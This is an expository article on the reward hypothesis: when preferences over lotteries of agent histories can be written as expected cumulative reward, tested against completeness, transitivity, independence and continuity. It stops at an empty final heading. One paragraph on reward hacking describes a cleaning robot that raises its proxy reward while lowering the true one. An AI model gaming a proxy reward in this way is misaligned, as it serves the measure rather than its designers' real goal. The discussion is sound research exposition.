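# When preferences over outcome distributions can be expressed as expected cumulative reward

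## What it means for a reward function to express a preference

Reinforcement learning is the part of computer science that studies agents, usually programs, that learn how to act by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a basic cycle in which the agent picks an action, the environment (everything outside the agent) responds with an observation, and the agent acts again. A reward function assigns numbers to what happens during this cycle, and the agent looks for a way of acting that makes their expected sum as large as possible.

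People usually start from judgments rather than numbers, such as that one result is better than another, or that a safe middling result is better than a gamble on a very good one. A preference relation records these judgments as comparisons between pairs of possible results, showing which is at least as good. The problem is to determine when a reward function can replace a preference relation without changing any of the judgments.

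According to one influential claim, preferences can always be expressed as expected cumulative reward. This claim, the reward hypothesis, holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes comes down to "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the signal is the reward. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, attributes it to the computer scientist Richard Sutton and dates it to 2004. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count it among three dogmas that have shaped the field.

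In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) pair the reward hypothesis with John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. But Sutton's statement of the hypothesis is informal, and nobody can prove or refute it before deciding what counts as a goal and what a reward may depend on. Bowling and colleagues therefore set out to list the exact requirements on a goal under which the hypothesis holds. The question also matters in practice, because developers train language models on people's comparisons between outputs. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) observe that the theoretical guarantees for such methods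 assume that some reward function underlies the comparisons, so the guarantees don't apply if no such function exists.

### Steps, histories and outcome distributions

A step is an observation and the action the agent takes in response. A history is a finite sequence of steps in time order, including the empty history, which has no steps. When every run lasts the same number of steps, a complete history is called a trajectory.

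Suppose an agent either works (W) or pauses (P) at each step. It always sees the same thing, so steps differ only in the action taken. There are seven histories of length at most two: the empty history, P, W, PP, WP, PW and WW. WP means working first, then pausing.

A policy gives the probability of each action, given the history and the newest observation. An environment gives the probability of each next observation, given the history. Both may depend on the entire past. Colaço Carr and colleagues give the example of a language model talking to a user, where the observations are the user's messages and the actions are the model's replies. The user's next message may depend on everything written so far.

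Together the two rules produce a probability distribution over histories. The environment draws an observation, the policy draws an action, the pair joins the history, and the cycle starts over. To find the probability of one particular history of $n$ steps, multiply the chances of every draw along it. Bowling and colleagues write this as

$$D_n^{\pi}(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_n,a_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} e(o_i\mid o_1,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})\,\pi(a_i\mid o_1,a_1,\dots,o_i),$$

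where $e$ is the environment, $\pi$ is the policy, and $o_i$ and $a_i$ are the observation and action at step $i$.

In the W/P example, the environment contributes only factors of 1 because there is only one possible observation. Suppose the policy picks W with probability 3/4 at the first step, then with probability 2/3 after a W and probability 1 after a P. Then WW has probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, WP has 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, PW has 1/4 × 1 = 1/4, and PP has 0. These four probabilities form an outcome distribution, or lottery, and preferences over outcomes depend on nothing else about the policy.

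For lotteries $A$ and $B$ and a number $p$ between 0 and 1, the mixture $pA+(1-p)B$ is the lottery that draws from $A$ with probability $p$ and from $B$ otherwise. The preference relations considered here compare lotteries as well as single histories, because an agent in an uncertain world can rarely choose a history directly.

### The expected reward criterion

Write $A\preceq B$ when the lottery $B$ is at least as good as the lottery $A$, and $A\sim B$ when each is at least as good as the other. Colaço Carr and colleagues, who work with trajectories of a fixed length $T$, define what it takes for a reward function to express such a relation. There must be a function $r$ from histories to real numbers such that, for any two distributions $A$ and $B$ over trajectories,

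$$A\preceq B\iff \mathbb{E}_A\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(H_t)\right]\le \mathbb{E}_B\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(H_t)\right].$$

$H_t$ is the history up to time $t$, so the reward at that time, $r(H_t)$, may depend on everything that has happened so far. The sum adds the rewards along one trajectory, and $\mathbb{E}_A$ averages that sum over trajectories drawn from $A$. The formula means that $B$ is at least as good as $A$ exactly when the expected total reward under $B$ is at least as large as under $A$.

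The double arrow requires strict preferences to correspond to strict inequalities in expected cumulative reward, and ties to equalities. A reward of zero everywhere therefore expresses only complete indifference, even though it never reverses a strict preference.

The phrase "any two distributions" also matters, because two reward functions can rank individual trajectories identically and still express different preferences when chance is involved. Suppose one function gives 1 for each W and 0 for each P, so the totals are 0 for PP, 1 for WP, 1 for PW and 2 for WW. A second function gives the same rewards, except that a W directly after a W gives 9, which raises the total for WW to 10. Both functions rank the four trajectories in the same order. Under the first, a fair coin toss between WW and PP has an expected total of 1, which ties with a certain WP. Under the second, the coin toss has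 an expected total of 5 and is preferred to WP, which still has a total of 1.

A single reward number has no meaning on its own. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, use terms from linguistics to describe reward as a notation whose meaning is the preference relation it refers to. Two reward functions with quite different numbers mean the same thing when they refer to the same preference relation.

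### Expressing a ranking and making one policy optimal

Making the desired behaviour optimal under a reward function is a much weaker condition than capturing a goal, and it can always be met for a large class of behaviours. Suppose a deterministic policy chooses actions based only on the current state, a description of the present situation that includes everything relevant to what happens next. We can define a reward function that gives +1 whenever the agent takes the action this policy picks and −1 whenever it takes another. If all runs have the same length, the policy is optimal because it earns +1 at every step, the most any policy can earn.

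Where runs can end early, rewards of +1 may give the agent a reason to prolong the run, which rewards of 0 and −1 avoid. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a more general form of this second version. If each state has a non-empty set of allowed actions, and the reward is 0 for those actions and −1 for the rest, then the optimal policies are exactly the ones that take only allowed actions. The restriction to deterministic policies matters if the desired policy must be the only optimal one. For example, no reward that depends only on the latest step makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the unique optimal policy.

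The recipe works equally well for a sensible policy and an absurd one, which suggests that it captures very little about a goal. Whoever writes the reward must also know the right behaviour beforehand. Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals through behaviour for a related reason: the agent's computation would then consist only of carrying out the policy that defines its goal.

Specifying only the best policy leaves out the order among all the others. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, illustrate this with a small grid world that has a goal square and a fire square, both of which end the run. They regard walking into the fire as bad and staying at the start for ever as neutral, but the task of reaching the goal as fast as possible does not distinguish between the two. The 0/−1 recipe ranks them in the wrong order. An agent that keeps bumping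 against the wall at the start square gets −1 at every step for ever, which is the worst possible total, while an agent that walks into the fire gets only a few penalties before the run ends.

How a reward function ranks policies below the best one also matters, because in practice the agent often doesn't follow the best policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, treat optimisation as a search through a sequence of candidate policies that may stop short of the optimum. In their example, the true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 3, but the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for each room. Cleaning the whole house is the unique best policy under both reward functions. However, the designer's rewards rank cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) above cleaning only the kitchen (1), while the true rewards rank it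 below (2.5 against 3). A robot that has not yet learned to clean all three rooms could therefore increase its reward by switching from the kitchen to the other two rooms, which lowers the true reward.

### Choices to settle before any test

Whether a reward function can express a given preference depends on some choices about the set-up, and these choices differ across published results.

One difference is the length of the histories being compared. Colaço Carr and colleagues fix the horizon, arguing that people who judge an agent's runs can only rank finite ones. With a horizon of two steps, the W/P example has four outcomes: PP, WP, PW and WW. Bowling and colleagues compare lotteries over histories of every finite length, including the empty one, so the outcomes include all seven histories of up to two steps, along with longer ones. If W has a reward of 1 and P has a reward of −1, adding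 5 to both raises every two-step total by 10 and leaves the order of the four trajectories unchanged. But it also moves the history P, a single pause, from below the empty history to above it, and this change is visible only when histories of different lengths are compared.

Whether a reward expresses a preference also depends on which lotteries the preference relation has to compare. The criterion above covers all distributions over trajectories, including trajectories that could never occur in the agent's environment. Bowling and colleagues favour this breadth because it separates the goal from the environment, which only limits what the agent can bring about. A reward that meets this broad criterion remains correct when the environment changes, but the criterion requires preferences over impossible outcomes. For some purposes, Colaço Carr and colleagues need only attainable trajectories,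 those that have a positive probability under at least one policy. A still narrower option is to compare only the lotteries that policies actually produce in one known environment, as Abel and colleagues do when they describe goals as sets or orderings of policies. This excludes some lotteries over attainable trajectories. For example, if a fair coin decides what the agent sees first, no policy can make heads come up nine times in ten, although both sides are attainable.

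The choice with the largest effect is what the reward may depend on. Someone who values variety might rank WP and PW equal, and both above WW and PP. A history-based reward can express this by giving 1 when the second step differs from the first. A reward that depends only on the latest step cannot, because a pause would have to be worth more than work after a W and less than work after a P, but each kind of step has only one reward value. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an ordering of policies with the same structure, in which two policies that use both actions A and B tie, and both rank above the two that use only A or only B. Latest-step rewards cannot induce this ordering, but reward machines, which also use a finite memory of earlier steps, can.

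The main drawback of always letting the reward depend on the whole history is the storage and computation this can require. For runs of twenty W/P steps, a latest-step reward consists of two numbers, while a history-based one may need more than two million. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute a history-based reward at all. But the latest step often gives too little information. Murphy mentions an agent in the video game Minecraft that is instructed to shear a sheep for wool. A single frame may not show whether the agent has done it, so the MineDojo system scored a window of recent frames instead.

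The remaining choice is whether to discount. A discount multiplier is a factor by which a step scales the value of everything after it. History-based rewards don't need one, because the designer can build the scaling into the rewards themselves. For latest-step rewards, discounting affects which preferences can be expressed. Without it, WP and PW always tie because they contain the same two steps. If W earns a reward of 1, P earns 0 and each step halves the value of what follows, WP is worth 1 and PW is worth 1/2, so the agent prefers to work first.

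The table gives the answer for each choice. The "four conditions" are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The results for latest-step rewards assume that histories vary in length.

| The reward may depend on | Preferences that some reward function expresses |
|---|---|
| The whole history | Exactly those that satisfy the four conditions |
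| The latest step and a finite memory | Some that are out of reach for the latest step alone, such as the taste for variety |
| The latest step, with a discount multiplier from 0 to 1 for each step | Exactly those that satisfy the four conditions and temporal gamma-indifference: putting a step in front of two lotteries scales the strength of preference between them by that step's multiplier |
| The latest step, in a plain sum | Exactly those that satisfy the same five conditions with every multiplier equal to 1 |

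## Testing a preference for the four conditions

If a preference fails completeness, transitivity, independence or continuity, no reward function expresses it, even when the reward may depend on the whole history. The proofs are short. Write $V(A)$ for the expected total reward under a lottery $A$. This is an ordinary real number, and the value of a mixture is the matching average of the values of its parts:

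$$V(pA+(1-p)C)=p\,V(A)+(1-p)\,V(C).$$

Under the expected reward criterion, $A\preceq B$ exactly when $V(A)\le V(B)$, so all four conditions follow from facts about numbers. The converse is that every preference meeting the four conditions has a reward function. Its proof, in the next section, requires constructing one.

We can test a preference by questioning the person who holds it. One set of answers is enough to show that a condition fails, but answers alone can't prove that it holds, because each condition covers infinitely many lotteries. The person must eventually either accept the condition as a principle or leave the matter open. An apparent failure is also worth checking, because the person may have misread the question, or the description of the outcomes may omit something they care about.

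### Completeness

Completeness requires that for any lotteries $A$ and $B$, either $A\preceq B$ or $B\preceq A$. If both hold, the two are tied. A preference fails this condition if neither holds for some pair, meaning that the two lotteries can't be compared. A ranking by expected reward always satisfies completeness, because for any two real numbers, one is at most as large as the other.

People may say "they're equal" when they mean that they can't compare. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana, which is a tie, from having no preference between them at all. To tell which it is, it helps to ask whether a slight improvement to one option would settle the choice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), someone is choosing between a career in the military and a career as a priest,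 and neither seems better. If the careers were exactly tied, the person would choose the military after a small raise in its salary. If the person is still as undecided as before, there was no tie. Treating the careers as tied anyway would avoid a failure of completeness but violate transitivity, because the priesthood would tie with both the ordinary and the better-paid military career, even though the person prefers the better-paid one.

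Suppose every outcome has a score for happiness and a score for justice, and someone considers one lottery at least as good as another if and only if its expected scores are at least as high on both. Then lotteries with expected scores of (3, 1) and (1, 3) are not comparable, so the preference is incomplete. Raising the first to (3.1, 1) improves it, but it still isn't comparable with (1, 3). Any single reward built from the two scores fixes an exchange rate that the person never specified. With equal weights, for example, (3, 1) and (1, 3) tie, so the extra 0.1 makes the first lottery preferred.

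Abel and colleagues, in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a real drawback of using rewards. They argue that happiness and justice may be incomparable, and so may two concrete experiences such as a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball, except in some respect such as mass or length. On their view, anyone who writes down a reward function has already rejected the possibility of incomparable values. They say completeness requires a "genuine preference" between all pairs of experiences, which is slightly too strong, because completeness also allows ties. But their objection still holds, because the small-improvement test suggests that a tie is often the wrong description.

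One reply is that a better option always exists but is hard to identify. On this view, the person is uncertain about their own values and can treat this like any other uncertainty. Someone who thinks the right weight on happiness is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4 would rank lotteries as if it were 1/2, which restores completeness. This works only for people who accept that there is a right weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three other views: that it is indeterminate which option is better, that the options cannot be compared, or, as Chang holds, that they are on a par, meaning they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal.

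An agent always has to do something, but it can choose without a complete ranking, so its choices need not reveal one. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that an incomplete preference can have a utility function that respects all its strict preferences, though the function adds comparisons that the agent never made. The whole set of such functions represents the preference better than any one of them. In the happiness and justice example, the set contains one function for each possible weight. One rule permits any option that is best under at least one function in the set. A looser rule permits any option that no single rival beats under every function. With the options (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), the looser rule permits all three, while the stricter rule excludes (1.5, 1.5), which is not best under any weight.

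When a preference is incomplete, a designer can still pick one reward from the set. That reward will never contradict a comparison the person made, but it doesn't express the preference, and an agent trained on it will trade justice for happiness at a rate nobody endorsed.

### Transitivity

If $A\preceq B$ and $B\preceq C$, transitivity requires $A\preceq C$. The relation $\le$ on numbers is transitive, so any ranking by expected reward is too. We can test a person's preferences for transitivity by taking three options and asking about each pair separately. The clearest failure is a cycle, where the person strictly prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$, and $C$ to $A$.

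Bowling and colleagues discuss this condition in only one sentence, where they say that no coherent goal can contain a cycle. The usual argument for their view is that a person with cyclic preferences will pay for a series of swaps that leaves them with what they had at the start. Starting with $A$, they pay a little to swap it for $C$, a little more to swap $C$ for $B$, and a little more to swap $B$ for $A$. This is a good argument against cycles in one person's preferences, but it is weaker when the preferences come from combining several people's answers.

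This happens when the developer of a language model fits one reward to the comparisons of many annotators. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give an example with three responses to one prompt. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in 2/3 of the judgments. Three annotators, each with transitive preferences, can produce this pattern if one ranks the responses 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, another 2, 3, 1, and the last 3, 1, 2. Social choice theorists call the pattern a Condorcet cycle.

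No reward can reproduce these frequencies. The usual model for fitting rewards to comparisons takes the probability that response $y$ beats response $y'$ to be $F(r(y)-r(y'))$, where $F(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. A probability of 2/3 corresponds to a reward difference of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A perfect fit would therefore need

$$r(y_1)-r(y_2)=r(y_2)-r(y_3)=r(y_3)-r(y_1)=\log 2.$$

The three reward differences always add up to zero, but they would have to add up to $3\log 2$ to match the frequencies. The developer's best option is to give all three responses the same reward. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, although two thirds of the annotators prefer one response in each pair.

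Matching the frequencies is a stricter requirement than transitivity. If the first response beats the second 90% of the time, the second beats the third 90% of the time, and the first beats the third only 60% of the time, the majority ranking is transitive and a reward can reproduce the order. But the two 90% results imply a larger reward gap between the first and third responses than the 60% result does, so no reward reproduces the percentages. So although a cycle and a poor fit to comparison data are both evidence that the preference has no reward function, the poor fit is weaker evidence.

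The developer may not notice a cycle if the reward model is given too little information about each response. Dong and colleagues describe responses by two yes-or-no features, one of which is the same for the first and third responses. A model given only this feature must assign those two responses equal rewards, which hides the cycle but also predicts an even split where the annotators split 2 to 1. A model given both features can distinguish all the responses, but no rewards it assigns can fit the cycle. Dong and colleagues prove that the model's excess error is the sum of two parts, one from failing to distinguish responses and one from comparisons that no reward can fit together. Richer features reduce the first part and tend to raise the second. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

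The cycle doesn't clearly show that a reasonable goal can be intransitive, because it's hard to say whose goal it would be. Each annotator passes the test, and the group has no goal until somebody decides how to combine the answers. Majority voting on each pair is one way. Another is to average the annotators' utilities, which always gives a transitive ranking because it ranks the responses by a single number. If every annotator assigns 2 to their favourite response, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, all three responses average 1 and tie. If the third annotator's utilities are twice as large, the third response wins with an average of 5/3, against 4/3 for the first and 1 for the second. Averaging therefore requires somebody to compare how strongly different people feel, and majority votes don't contain that information.

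### Independence

Independence concerns what happens when we mix two lotteries with the same third one. For all $A$, $B$ and $C$, and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$A\preceq B\iff pA+(1-p)C\preceq pB+(1-p)C.$$

With expected rewards, the right-hand side means $pV(A)+(1-p)V(C)\le pV(B)+(1-p)V(C)$. Subtract the shared term, divide by $p$, and what remains is $V(A)\le V(B)$.

Bowling and colleagues suggest testing independence with two questions about fruit. The first is whether you prefer an apple to a banana. The second is which of two coins you would rather flip, if both have the same chance of heads and give chocolate on tails, but one gives an apple on heads and the other gives a banana. Independence requires the same preference in both cases, whatever the chance of heads, because the coins differ only in which fruit you get on heads.

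An ordinary goal fails this test. Suppose a designer wants to maximize the expected base score while keeping the expected safety score at or above 0. Any lottery that meets the safety requirement ranks above any that doesn't, and lotteries that meet it rank by expected base score. Take three outcomes $a$, $b$ and $c$ with the scores below.

| Lottery | Expected base score | Expected safety score | Meets the requirement |
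|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| $b$ | 2 | −1 | No |
| $c$ | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Even mix of $a$ and $c$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Even mix of $b$ and $c$ | 1 | 0 | Yes |

$a$ beats $b$ because $b$ is not safe enough. But the even mix of $b$ and $c$ beats the even mix of $a$ and $c$, because the extra safety in $c$ makes up for the shortfall in $b$. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example with two-step histories. Since the ranking reverses instead of just becoming a tie, the goal fails even weak independence, the one-way version of the condition.

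Adding safety to the reward with weight $\lambda$ doesn't help. The totals would be 1 for $a$, $2-\lambda$ for $b$ and $\lambda$ for $c$. Ranking $a$ above $b$ requires $\lambda>1$, but ranking the mixes correctly requires $\lambda<1$. Letting the reward depend on the whole history doesn't help either, because expected safety depends on the whole lottery. A run that ends in $b$ is the same sequence of steps whether or not the agent might have ended up with $c$, so it has to get the same reward in both cases.

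*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) shows how the same problem appears when an agent searches for a good policy. A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained MDP has one reward to maximise and others whose expected totals must reach given thresholds. Szepesvári points out that this is the easiest way to state many practical problems, such as limiting the spread of a virus while keeping the economy going, or making a self-driving car safe, efficient and comfortable.

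His example has two states, left and right. On the left, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns a base score of 1 and a safety score of −1. On the right, it can only stay, which earns 1 on both. To keep the arithmetic simple, only the first step counts. The agent starts on the left with probability 2/3, and its expected safety score must be at least 0. Always moving gives an expected base score of 1 but an expected safety score of −1/3, which violates the requirement. Always staying meets the requirement but gives an expected base score of only 1/3. The best permitted policy moves from the left with probability 1/2, which gives an expected base score of 2/3 and an expected safety score of 0.

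A single reward meant to produce this policy could be base plus $\lambda$ times safety. Moving then earns $1-\lambda$ and staying earns 0, so the agent should always move if $\lambda$ is below 1 and always stay if it is above 1. At $\lambda=1$ every policy is optimal, including the ones that break the requirement. Szepesvári calls the hope of finding the right weight the "scalarization fallacy". His general argument is that an ordinary MDP with one reward always has an optimal policy that never randomises, while in this constrained problem every policy that never randomises is either forbidden or worse than the best permitted one.

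He compares the situation to rock, paper, scissors. If your opponent picks each option equally often, every strategy earns you the same on average, so your expected winnings give you no reason to randomise. You should still randomise, because otherwise your opponent can change their play and exploit you. Similarly, the correct policy for a constrained problem would stay optimal even if somebody readjusted the weight $\lambda$ in response to it.

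This suggests a method that Szepesvári also describes, in which $\lambda$ is adjusted quickly while the policy improves slowly. In a small simulation with one state and two actions, the policy settled at the required probability of 1/2. When he reversed the speeds, it kept swinging between the two extremes. He had not seen a complete analysis of the method. The method lets designers reuse techniques built for a single reward, but $\lambda$ keeps changing during learning, so still no fixed reward expresses the goal. He concludes that the reward hypothesis "appears to be limiting" for problems with constraints of this kind.

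The difficulty extends beyond constraints. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) study goals stated as convex functions of how often the agent visits each state-action pair in the long run. This class includes constrained problems and some forms of learning from demonstrations. They show that a reward that is a fixed function of the current state and action cannot, in general, capture these goals.

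### Allais's choices

The best-known case against independence, which doesn't involve constraints, comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In 1953 he asked people to make two choices between lotteries with very large prizes. The lotteries are easiest to picture as draws from a hundred numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, option 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
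| First choice, option 2 | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, option 3 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, option 4 | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people take the certain million in the first choice, and then take option 4, the 10% chance of 5 million, over an 11% chance of 1 million. But within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the person picks. Only the first eleven tickets make a difference, and they are identical in the two choices. In terms of a utility $u$, preferring option 1 to option 2 means

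$$0.11\,u(1\text{ million})>0.10\,u(5\text{ million})+0.01\,u(0),$$

and preferring option 4 to option 3 means exactly the opposite.

Independence rules out some kinds of caution but not all, although *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al.) cites this paradox as showing that it rules out risk-sensitive goals. Someone who finds 5 million only slightly better than 1 million, with utilities of 10.5 for 5 million, 10 for 1 million and 0 for nothing, will choose options 1 and 3. This person is very cautious about money but satisfies independence. A person violates independence by switching between the safe and the risky side when the only change is in a prize that both options share. Penalizing the variance of the total, another common way to ask for caution, can lead to the same kind of violation.

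People can dispute what the choices prove about goals. Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of human irrationality in general by separating people's goals from how they pursue them. Someone who switches in Allais's choices may decide, after seeing the table, that it was a mistake. Others keep their answers because they value the certainty of the million in itself.

The outcomes in the table may be described too coarsely. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million is a different experience from ending up with nothing after a long shot. A history-based reward can reflect this difference if the history includes the offer as an observation, because the two cases are then different histories and can have different rewards. But this defence needs a limit, because if every change in the alternatives created a new outcome, no set of choices could violate independence. A reasonable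 rule is to allow a finer description only when the person would care about the difference even without a wish to make their answers consistent.

### Consistency over time

A stronger argument for independence is that an agent that violates it can end up abandoning its own plan. Suppose a fair coin decides what the agent faces. On tails it gets $c$, and on heads it chooses between $a$ and $b$. Before the toss, the agent prefers to plan on $b$, because it ranks the even mix of $b$ and $c$ above the even mix of $a$ and $c$. But if the coin lands heads, it prefers $a$, because $b$ breaks the safety requirement. If it reconsiders at that point, it will switch to $a$, so its behaviour as a whole will amount to the mix it ranked lower. Before the toss, it would have given up any amount less than half a point of base score, on heads and tails alike, to be forced to stick to $b$.

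Bowling and colleagues turn this into a condition that they call sequential consistency. Write $h\cdot A$ for the lottery in which the history $h$ happens first and $A$ follows. Write $C[h\to A]$ for the lottery $C$ with everything after $h$ replaced by $A$. For any $h$ that has a positive chance of happening under $C$, they require

$$h\cdot A\succ h\cdot B\iff C[h\to A]\succ C[h\to B].$$

In words, the better continuation after $h$ should be the same whether $h$ is only a possibility or has already happened. This follows from independence. If $C$ passes through $h$ with probability $q$, then $C[h\to A]$ is a mixture of $h\cdot A$, with weight $q$, and the rest of $C$, which stays the same when $B$ replaces $A$. Bowling and colleagues think that a person might reasonably reject independence, but that sequential consistency is much harder to reject. Constrained goals violate both independence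 and sequential consistency.

They compare this with a well-known reversal in behavioural economics. Someone may prefer \$110 in 101 days to \$100 in 100 days, but after 100 days take the \$100 rather than wait another day. Most of us would call that a lapse of patience, not a goal. The constrained agent's reversal is similar, except that it is triggered by the result of a coin toss rather than the passing of time.

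In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond generalised the argument with a proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it shows that anyone who does not maximise expected utility will be either inconsistent over time or "non-consequentialist", meaning that they let something other than the remaining consequences affect their choices. Defenders of other theories can try to show that the proof does not apply to their theory, or accept the result but deny that it is a defect.

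Mark Machina takes the latter course in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989). The argument assumes that after the toss, the agent should evaluate its options as if tails had never been possible. Machina objects that this assumption is independence in another form, so it can't be used to persuade someone who rejects independence. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose one herself. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin reminds his mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks for another toss. She refuses because he has already had his chance, which is a good reason even though that chance is past and came to nothing.

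Edward McClennen reaches a similar conclusion in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He defends "resolute choice", in which an agent picks the plan that is best at the start and then carries it out, even when it would choose differently if it considered only what lies ahead. A resolute agent in the coin example takes $b$ on heads and so avoids the loss described in the argument.

If the histories record the toss, a history-based reward can account for the mother's behaviour. Suppose the reward is 1 when the treat goes to the winner of the first toss and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then highest when she tosses once and keeps to the result, which is what she does. However, it is just as high when the coin is rigged in Abigail's favour and nothing in the history reveals it. If the mother cares about the odds themselves, and not only about whether somebody tossed a coin, no reward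 on histories can express her preference.

Expected safety is like the odds in this respect, and whether the constrained goal is reasonable seems to depend on what the safety requirement is for. Bowling and colleagues mention a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. A company running thousands of such taxis may care about the fleet's average safety score. Extra safety on some trips can then make up for a shortfall on others, and each taxi should carry out the plan made for the whole fleet. In that case Machina's reply is convincing, and the company should not expect one fixed reward to express its goal. But if the requirement is meant to protect the passengers on each trip, greater safety on a different trip doesn't help them. The designer should then apply the requirement to each run, for example by subtracting 10 from the reward of any run with a negative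 safety score. The totals are then 1 for $a$, −8 for $b$ and 0 for $c$, and $a$ now beats $b$ both alone and in the mixes. The revised goal passes all four tests, provided the designer accepts that a small enough chance of an unsafe run can be worth taking.

### Continuity

Some people won't accept that, and their goals fail the last condition. Continuity requires that whenever $A\preceq B\preceq C$, there is some $p$ between 0 and 1 for which

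$$pA+(1-p)C\sim B.$$

The question to ask is how likely the worst option would have to be before a gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. Expected rewards always supply an answer. If $V(A)=V(C)$, then $V(B)$ equals both and any $p$ will do. Otherwise,

$$p=\frac{V(C)-V(B)}{V(C)-V(A)}$$

gives the mixture an expected reward of exactly $V(B)$, and this $p$ lies between 0 and 1 because $V(B)$ lies between the other two values.

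A goal that uses a second score only to break ties has no such point of indifference. Suppose a delivery robot's owner wants the highest possible chance of delivering a parcel, and cares about quietness only when those chances are equal. Scoring each outcome first for delivery and then for quietness, let $A$ be a noisy failure (0, 0), $B$ a quiet failure (0, 1), and $C$ a noisy delivery (1, 0). The owner ranks $C$ above $B$ and $B$ above $A$. Suppose we mix $A$ and $C$, with probability $p$ of $A$. If $p$ is less than 1, the owner prefers the mixture to $B$ because it has some chance of a delivery and $B$ has none. If $p$ equals 1, the mixture is just $A$, which is worse than $B$ because it is noisier. So no value of $p$ makes the owner indifferent between the mixture and $B$.

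This goal passes the other three tests. The owner can compare any two lotteries, and the order has no cycles. Independence also holds, because mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks the difference in each score by the same factor. The mixing never changes which lottery has the higher score or whether the first scores are equal. Continuity therefore doesn't follow from the other conditions, and someone who accepts them still has to be asked about it. The mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 and obtained utilities with several components instead of a single number.

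The safety requirement from the previous example also fails continuity. It ranks $a$ above $c$ and $c$ above $b$, but any mixture of $a$ and $b$ that contains even a little of $b$ has a negative expected safety score and so ranks below $c$. Bowling and colleagues also argue that constrained goals break continuity, but their printed example treats as unsafe a history that must be safe for their independence example to work. The example with $a$, $b$ and $c$ avoids that problem. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe a zero-tolerance goal that fails in much the same way, because any chance of an unacceptable event, however small, puts a lottery below every lottery that avoids the event completely.

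One argument that a reasonable goal need not be continuous appeals to infinite value. Pascal held that eternal life with God is infinitely valuable, so any chance of it, however small, outweighs every worldly good. If such an outcome exists, no mixture that includes it can tie with something finite, as continuity requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to adapt expected utility theory. Some philosophers let utilities take values beyond the real numbers, which preserves a version of continuity. Others use lists of scores in order of priority, which gives continuity up. Neither approach produces an ordinary reward function, whose values must be real numbers.

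However, absolute priority has consequences that few people would accept. The robot's owner must put up with any amount of noise, all day, to raise the chance of delivery by one in a billion. Perhaps the owner would accept this if human lives were at stake instead of parcels. Even then, the second score would almost never affect the robot's choice, because in an uncertain world two policies rarely have exactly the same chance of success. Someone who wants quietness to count in practice must be willing to give up a tiny chance of delivery for it, which means accepting a break-even probability.

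If the owner does insist on strict priority, a reward can still come close. A reward of $M$ for a delivery and 1 for quietness, with $M$ much larger than 1, puts all single outcomes in the right order. A gamble that delivers noisily with probability $q$, and otherwise fails noisily, has expected reward $Mq$, while a quiet failure has reward 1. The ranking of these two options is therefore wrong when $q$ is below $1/M$, and they have equal value when $q$ is exactly $1/M$. With $M=1000$, the ranking is wrong only when the chance of delivery is less than one in a thousand. A larger $M$ shrinks this range, but no finite value removes it.

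## Building a reward from a preference that passes

If a preference satisfies all four conditions, some history-based reward expresses it, and the proof gives a method for finding one. The hard part is finding a utility, which is a number $u(x)$ for each outcome $x$ such that the expected value of $u$ ranks all lotteries as the person does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such a utility exists exactly when the four conditions hold. Once we have the utility, we can convert it into rewards using only subtraction.

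### From comparisons to utilities

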